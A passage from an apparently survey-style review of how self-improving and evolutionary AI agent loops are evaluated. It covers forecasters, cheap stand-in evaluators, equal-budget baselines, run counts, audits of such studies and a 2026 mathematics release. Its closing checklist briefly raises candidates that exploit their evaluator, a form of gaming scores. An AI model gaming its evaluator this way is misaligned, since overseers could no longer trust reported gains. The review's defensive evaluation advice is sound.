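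For coding tasks, the Brier loss measures task-level error by adding up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On one task where the patch failed its tests, an old version of the forecaster had given success a 57% chance and failed tests 34%. A newer version gave 32% and 58%, which reduced the loss from about 0.76 to 0.28. Across five coding runs, the newer version had the lower loss in 19 of 28 comparisons. Testing forecasters only on edits made after the forecasters were written is a sound way to stop them from memorising past results, and it needs no extra agent evaluations.

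Xie and colleagues compare runs by averaging the best score found so far after each generation, which rewards finding good agents early. On Polyglot, the median of this average over five runs was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it. On 166 held-out tasks, the chosen agents beat the starting agent by 13.25 percentage points with the forecaster and 5.42 without it.

Those runs had equal numbers of generations but very different costs. The forecasting runs used about 170 million tokens on average, compared with 49 million for the ordinary hyperagent system. With equal token budgets, the advantage fell from 46% to 10.9%. The extra tokens went partly on full evaluations, because many more children passed the screen:

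| Version | Average best score | Children given full evaluation | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.210 | 5% | 49 |
| Every draft revised, no forecast | 0.262 | 35% | 139 |
| Some drafts revised, fixed forecaster | 0.279 | 30% | 135 |
| Every draft revised, evolving forecaster | 0.289 | 57.5% | 208 |
| Some drafts revised, evolving forecaster | 0.306 | 45% | 170 |

More than half of the gain appeared when the meta agent had to reconsider every draft without a forecast. Whether the forecast adds anything further is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the full method and reconsideration alone includes zero (−0.065 to 0.093, or −0.063 to 0.048 with equal tokens). A reconsideration step is easy to add to any loop and worth trying before building a forecaster.

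The gains elsewhere were smaller. In runs that combined paper review with robotics, the average best score rose by 5.9% for paper review and 3.9% for the two domains together. A forecaster from one of these runs was then used for mathematical grading, without the agents it had evolved alongside. It raised the average best score by 3.4% compared with a fresh forecaster, or by 2.3% when token use was equal. On 100 held-out solutions, the median score was 4 points higher than with a fresh forecaster and 8 points higher than with no forecaster.

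The transferred instructions were general, such as starting from the parent's result on each task and adjusting it to account for the edit, so it makes sense that they would help on other tasks. But all five transfer runs used the same forecaster, which the researchers had chosen partly because it had few rules tied to its old tasks. The result therefore shows only that one well-chosen forecaster transferred.

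### Cheap stand-ins and how to check them

When the real test is too slow to run on most candidates, the loop can score them with a stand-in. This can be a small training run in place of a large one, or a simulator in place of a physical machine. The robotics experiment in *Hyperagents*, for instance, ran entirely in simulation. The stand-in can also be a learned surrogate, which is a model fitted to past results that predicts the score directly.

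A stand-in can be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate. By the formula for selection given earlier, the expected gain is the correlation between score and quality, multiplied by the gain from a perfect evaluator. These are the gains, in standard deviations of quality, for a stand-in with a correlation of 0.5:

| Method | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Real test on 10 candidates | 1.5 |
| Stand-in on 1,000 candidates | 1.6 |
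| Stand-in on 1,000, then the real test on its top 10 | 2.7 |

A thousand scores from an easy-to-run proxy are about as useful as ten real test scores, and using both works much better than using either alone. If the proxy's correlation with the real test is only 0.2, a thousand proxy scores are less useful than three real ones.

A loop needs the stand-in to rank candidates correctly, and the actual values matter much less. The ranking can be checked like this:

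1. Choose about 20 candidates, including some recent ones and some that the stand-in scored badly.
2. Score all of them with both the stand-in and the real test.
3. Count the pairs that both methods put in the same order. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, and guessing would get about 95 right.
4. Count again among the ten candidates that the stand-in ranks highest.
5. Repeat the check as the run goes on.

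Step 4 matters because the loop mostly chooses between good candidates, which is harder than telling a good candidate from a broken one. A stand-in that fails only step 4 can still screen out broken candidates, but the real test should choose among the rest. Step 5 is needed because selection favours candidates that the stand-in overrates.

Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, ran a large check of this kind at Google. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that can bind a protein. The researchers had laboratory results for 1,441 strands, 292 of which bound the protein myoglobin, and tested how well 12 computational measures predicted those results. They judged each measure by the chance that it scores a random binder above a random non-binder, which is 0.5 for guessing.

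Ten of the 12 measures scored between 0.36 and 0.52. Several were worse than guessing, and a loop that relied on them would have favoured the wrong strands. The best two reached 0.73 and 0.76, but they measure only how stably and cleanly a strand folds and use no information about myoglobin, so they could weed out strands that don't fold properly but not pick the best binders. None of the 12 was fitted to earlier laboratory results, so the test doesn't rule out that a surrogate trained on those results would work.

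Real measurements can also correct a stand-in. *Scaling Science* (2026) proposes choosing the evaluator separately for each candidate, with physical tests for those that promise a large improvement or would settle a real uncertainty. If a predictor keeps overrating one class of candidates, measurements from that class recalibrate it. The proposed system is untested, but any stand-in should be corrected from outside the loop.

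### Three rounds in a laboratory

The aptamer study shows what a loop can do with only a few generations. Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per strand. AI agents designed roughly 1,000 strands, the laboratory made them all and tested them together, and the agents analysed the results before designing the next set. There were three rounds, with two target proteins. Among newly designed strands, these numbers bound their target:

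| Round | Thrombin | Myoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 167 (0.0%) | 20 of 196 (10.2%) |
| 2 | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) |
| 3 | 131 of 311 (42.1%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

With so few rounds, the reasons for failure were as useful as the scores. In the first round, the thrombin designs failed because each strand's working part stuck to the sequences attached for handling. The agents added a clamp to keep the two apart. For myoglobin, the agents had relied heavily on a four-stranded fold called a G-quadruplex. In the second round, the laboratory also tested the strands against other proteins, and only 19% of the myoglobin binders were specific to myoglobin, down from 75%. They traced nearly all the non-specific binding to G-quadruplexes and switched to other shapes. In the third round, 72% of the binders were specific.

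The combined test was itself a stand-in for measuring each strand separately. Cutts and colleagues checked it on eight thrombin strands and found that its results had a correlation of 0.90 with individual measurements. The individual measurements also showed that entirely new designs bound weakly and that the strong binders were improved versions of sequences from the literature.

The rise in hit rates can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the researchers also switched from a general AI system to a more specialised one after the first round. The third round's recovery on myoglobin is better evidence that feedback helped, because the specialised system had also designed the second round, and the change of shapes followed directly from that round's data.

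### Training runs and live tests

Training a changed recommendation model takes hours, and finding out whether users like the result takes days or weeks. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube splits the work between two loops. The fast loop proposes changes, trains models and scores them on recorded data. The slow loop decides once a day which candidates to test live and which live tests to stop. Both loops use the same journal of results, so the fast loop can avoid kinds of change that scored well on recorded data but failed with users.

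Scores on recorded data are comparable only if they are defined the same way. When a candidate changes what the model is trained to predict, a lower training error no longer means a better model, so the YouTube system uses separate measures for such candidates. The real goal can also shift, because business aims and the mix of users change while a company waits for results (*AgentX*, 2026). This is another reason to keep rechecking any stand-in for that goal.

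*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) gives unusually full figures for a loop of this kind at Meta, which improved a large model that ranks the searches suggested to users when they tap the search bar. An early version of the loop tested one change at a time and scored it by how well the model predicted clicks. That score rewarded easy predictions, such as those for users who were already heading for a particular page, and improving it did not reliably improve results in live tests. The team replaced it with a score weighted 30% on errors in predicting clicks and 70% on errors in predicting what users did next, because the latter had tracked live results better in earlier experiments.

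The new version trained about seven changed models at a time, along with an unchanged one to show how much results varied by chance. The median run took 3.54 hours, but the loop completed 131 iterations in 31 days, or one every 5.7 hours. Some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the slowest run in each batch. One run in ten took more than 5.12 hours, so a batch of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one run that long. The campaign tested 1,097 changes and used about 360,000 GPU-hours, or more than 300 per change.

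The loop accepted 325 changes, but that count is a poor measure of how many helped. A change had to beat the unchanged model by 0.0005, the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. If those differences follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five. Also, 325 separate gains of at least 0.0005 would add up to at least 0.16, but the final model's error fell by only 0.022, from 0.661 to 0.639. Many of the accepted changes must have passed by chance, overlapped with others or never reached the final model.

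The live test is much better evidence, because it compared the finished model with the existing one on real users. Over more than a week, the number of searches rose by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 points. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and it is a sizeable one for a service that handles over a billion requests a day. Engineers had helped by suggesting ideas and blocking directions that kept failing. The live test also showed that the new model made the suggestions appear more slowly, which the loop's score had not taken into account.

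## Checking that the loop earned the gain

A held-out score or a live test can show that a loop's final program is better than its first, but not that the loop was necessary. A simpler method might have achieved the same gain for the same money.

### What an equal-cost comparison needs

A fair test gives three methods the same model, prompt, starting program, evaluator and total budget, then measures the results on the same held-out set:

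- independent attempts, where the model answers the same prompt many times and the evaluator picks the best answer
- repeated refinement, where the model keeps revising one program in response to the evaluator's feedback
- the evolutionary loop, with its archive and its rule for choosing parents.

Repeated independent attempts by the starting agent are a strong baseline. If one attempt solves a task with probability p, then N independent attempts solve it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2, five attempts succeed 67% of the time. The benefit is smaller on a real benchmark, where the agent fails some tasks on every attempt. DGM's agents evolved to try several times and pick the best result, which the starting agent could also have done with more compute.

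The budget should count whatever is scarce, which may be tokens, evaluations or hours. It should include failed candidates and model calls that only write notes or diagnose errors. For an evolved agent, it should also include the resources used to evolve it. If evolving the agent uses D and each of the n tasks it then does uses c, the average per task is c + D/n. DGM's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. Spread over 1,000 tasks, that adds $22 to each, enough for the starting agent to make nearly four more attempts at about $6 apiece. Spread over 100,000 tasks, it adds 22 cents to each.

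### One run or forty

Researchers usually run each evolutionary method once per task, or at most three times. Oved and colleagues ran AdaEvolve, EvoX and OpenEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and GPT-5-mini as the model. From the logs, they calculated the expected score of any smaller study. For a study with k runs of t iterations, they took the best score that any of the k runs had reached by iteration t, and averaged it over every possible choice of k runs from the 40.

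The number of runs can change which method wins. Suppose method A scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 in four runs, and method B scores 5 every time. With one run each, B leads by 5 to 4 on average. With two runs each, keeping the better score, A leads by 6.3 to 5, since the better scores from its six possible pairs of runs average (2 + 3 + 10 + 3 + 10 + 10) / 6 ≈ 6.3.

The same thing happened in the real runs. Higher scores are better in every row:

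| Task | Runs | AdaEvolve | EvoX | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 1,000) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| | 40 | 1.59 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| PRISM | 1 | 26.285 | 26.254 | 26.240 |
| | 40 | 26.788 | 26.256 | 26.256 |
| Avoiding small triangles (× 100) | 1 | 3.039 | 2.955 | 2.931 |
| | 40 | 3.498 | 3.523 | 3.388 |
| Circle packing | 1 | 2.6137 | 2.6141 | 2.5472 |
| | 40 | 2.6358 | 2.6360 | 2.6234 |

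On Cloudcast, where the task is to broadcast data at the lowest transfer cost, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with forty, while OpenEvolve falls from second to last. On PRISM, which schedules work for language models, the three are within 0.05 of each other with one run, but AdaEvolve leads by 0.53 with forty. On the fifth task, transaction scheduling, programs that skipped transactions distort the ranking.

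The one-run scores in the table are averages over 40 runs. Someone who runs each method only once gets one score per method, which could be much further off.

The forty-run scores also have a weakness, because with only 40 runs available, the best of forty is just the luckiest run. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast could come from one program, so the study is better evidence that rankings are unstable than that EvoX suits Cloudcast.

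The best way to divide a budget also varied. With about 800 candidates on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, though its score hardly changed with the number of runs. OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Logging the best score at every iteration takes almost no effort, and it lets anyone work out afterwards whether more short runs would have been better than a few long ones.

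### Counting tokens

Oved and colleagues gave each method the same number of candidates, but a candidate can take far more tokens in one method than in another. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, about $4 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted every model call towards that limit, including calls that wrote no program. The problems were 40 past AtCoder contests from the ALE-Bench benchmark. The methods could test programs on five public cases, and hidden cases decided the final score.

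| Method | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 22,000 | 1,402 |
| Independent attempts | 96 | 6,000 | 1,426 |
| AIDE, a tree search | 47 | 13,000 | 1,429 |
| Refinement in one long chain | 36 | 17,000 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 15,000 | 1,542 |
| Refinement with fresh starts | 54 | 11,000 | 1,560 |

Refinement with fresh starts writes a program from the problem statement, revises it for a few turns, then starts over. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, starts most later attempts from the best program so far and abandons those that stall. The two methods performed too similarly to tell apart, so building on the best program brought no clear benefit. Both clearly beat ShinkaEvolve and independent attempts.

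Programs from ShinkaEvolve's archive, included as inspiration, take up almost half of each prompt. That explains why it tested so few programs, but not the whole gap in scores. With twice the tokens, it tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve did at the normal budget, and still scored 108 points lower. OpenEvolve, which also keeps an archive, finished about 200 points behind both refinement methods in a separate batch.

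Xu and colleagues used their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve and started every method from the problem statement. ShinkaEvolve was still improving, gaining 54 points between 600,000 and 1.2 million tokens. Archives may be more useful in longer runs or with a strong starting program.

Results on new problems supported the case against the archive more clearly than the case for refinement. On ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, FlashEvolve scored 77.2, independent attempts 75.2, refinement with fresh starts 73.2 and ShinkaEvolve 62.1. The choice of method mattered less with Gemini 3 Flash, where the five methods tested scored within 42 points of each other on the 40 older contests.

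FlashEvolve scored zero on one contest in 9 of 18 runs, each time because it kept building on a program that had failed every public case. This fault is worth avoiding in any loop. Three further runs used a rule against building on a program until it passed at least one case, and two of them produced valid programs.

### Simple baselines in mathematics

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a collaboration between Oxford and Sakana AI, compares Sakana's ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One makes independent attempts. The other writes a batch of programs, then bases the next batch on a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score.

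With a budget of $20 per problem, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematics problems from AlphaEvolve, and independent attempts did so on four. ShinkaEvolve beat both on the other three, including circle packing, where it reached 2.63598 compared with 2.63590 for the batch method. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so another run could easily change a few of these results.

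AlphaEvolve's published results include an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap can't be credited to its search method.

The way researchers posed a problem often affected the result more than their search method did. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, every method lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. A comparison between two systems with different prompts or problem statements is therefore weak evidence about their search methods.

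With 50 programs per problem, each of the simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten AtCoder contests. The batch method beat the specialised system AIDE in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but independent attempts beat it in only two, so seeing earlier programs seems to help there.

### Evolved agents and extra attempts

The code around a model is often called its harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which evolved agents did not consistently beat extra attempts. They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. These are the average percentages solved with three models:

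| Method | Agent picks its answer without tests | At least one of five attempts passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness evolved for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the original harness solved about 68% of the tasks. Without tests, evolving one harness for all tasks brought no gain, perhaps because the agent had only its own assessment of what had gone wrong.

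A reusable harness could still be worthwhile if it helped on new tasks, where independent attempts would have to start again. So Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

Five rounds is a short run, though, compared with DGM's 80 turns. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), evolved harnesses kept improving as the budget grew from 10 iterations over 24 hours to 20 over 48. More independent attempts would probably also improve results, so this improvement does not show which method makes better use of the extra time.

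The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar games in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing. One version of the agent refined its play with a fixed harness. Another could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools during the game. Each version had a budget of 2,000 actions.

| Model | Fixed harness | Can rewrite memory | Can rewrite the whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
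| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools for jobs such as comparing one screen with the next. In one game, such changes raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gains were smaller, at 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

Terminal-Bench agents need little beyond a command line, which they have from the start, and they already solve most tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games left more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback. But the budget limited game actions, not tokens, so the agents that wrote tools may have cost more to run. The agents also adapted to one game at a time and kept no archive, so the result is evidence for self-modification but not for evolutionary search as a whole.

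### Other cases where the extra machinery helped

AlphaProof Nexus provides the clearest evidence that an archive helps. Its full version, which includes an archive, cost the least on the hardest Erdős problems, though it also used AlphaProof. DGM's gains shrank when it ran without its archive or with an editor that did not evolve, but the reservations given earlier apply to this result.

In AIDE², a strong model rewrote a research agent over 85 rounds. Xu and colleagues compare the results reported for AIDE² with their own on ten AtCoder contests, all with Gemini 3 Flash and at most $5 per problem. The original agent scored 1,536, the rewritten one 1,790, and refinement with fresh starts 1,566. The $5 limit doesn't cover the rewriting, which took about eight days, so whether the rewriting was worthwhile depends on how many problems the new agent goes on to solve.

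An agent can also improve without the system getting better at editing agents. To test whether the editor has improved, researchers have to give an earlier and a later version of it the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce. In a system called MetaRSI, the later editor added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. AIDE²'s comparison of editors was inconclusive.

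### How often studies make these checks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and among those 90:

| What the study reports | Share |
|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| A rival method with an equal budget | 37% |
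| At least two complete runs, each tested outside development | 22% |
| A control with useless or shuffled feedback | 19% |

The true shares may be lower. A language model did most of the initial coding, and a third reader who settled 177 disagreements between it and a human coder sided with the human in 174. In the sample that people checked, only 45% of such studies included a test on unused tasks and 14% included repeated complete runs.

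The control with useless feedback is the least familiar of these checks. If no change helps and the errors in the scores are independent, the ith score has a 1/i chance of being the highest so far. Counting the starting score as the first, a loop that keeps every new record will then accept an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/81, or about four, changes in 80 attempts. Errors are rarely independent on a real task, so the equivalent number comes from running the loop with shuffled feedback.

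Claims about better editors have the weakest support. Of the 26 studies that make such a claim, 23 report some related comparison, but only four use the same starting point and an equal budget. Chen and colleagues exclude the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* because it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. That seems too strict, since one of the experiment's conditions moved only the meta agent.

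A separate audit by Arce covered 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to its title, most of the papers fail on two or more points. Hu and Tang cite the audit as evidence that such studies commonly omit necessary controls.

### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. They span about 20 subfields, and Deutscher counts more than 80 on theoretical computer science (*OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math discoveries in major scientific milestone*, 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or advanced 372 of them, or about 9%, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026).

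So a strong model can solve open problems without the user building an archive, a rule for choosing parents or an evaluator for each problem. Solving an open problem with a loop is then not evidence that the loop was needed. The obvious comparison now is to give the same model the problem once, then several times, before starting an evolutionary search.

The release was not such a comparison, because no evolutionary loop tried the same problems with the same model. A loop might have solved some of the problems on which the model made no progress. A single prompt can also start a long computation in which the model explores and rejects many ideas, so one prompt can involve many attempts.

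Token costs are more informative than the number of prompts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions for ten earlier results, from August 2026, took roughly $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each. That is close to AlphaProof Nexus's few hundred dollars per solved problem, but the problems and models were different. The model behind the October papers had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, using a much larger search that took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Large searches are still useful, then, although thousands of agents working together need not form an evolutionary loop.

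The October release also provides little evidence about tasks outside mathematics. A model can check much of a proof by reasoning, but it has to run a program to measure the program's speed on a particular chip. Such tasks need feedback from an evaluator, and repeated refinement can use that feedback as well as an archive can.

### A checklist for reading a reported gain

A missing answer to one of these questions doesn't make a result wrong, but it narrows what the result supports.

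1. Did the starting version work? If it scored zero because of a formatting fault, compare the final score with a working baseline.
2. Did independent attempts and repeated refinement get the same model, prompt, starting program and evaluator?
3. Were total costs equal, counting failed candidates, supporting model calls and the cost of evolving any agent?
4. How many complete runs did each method get, and is the reported score an average or the best?
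5. Did the final test use tasks that had no influence on any choice, including which version to report?
6. If a model judged the results, did people or a different kind of check confirm them?
7. Has anyone looked for exploits in the best candidate and compared its score with a known limit?
8. If the claim is that the loop became better at improving agents, did the old and new editors start from the same agent with equal budgets?
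9. Do the tasks tested cover the whole claim? A gain on one benchmark does not support a claim about research or software in general.
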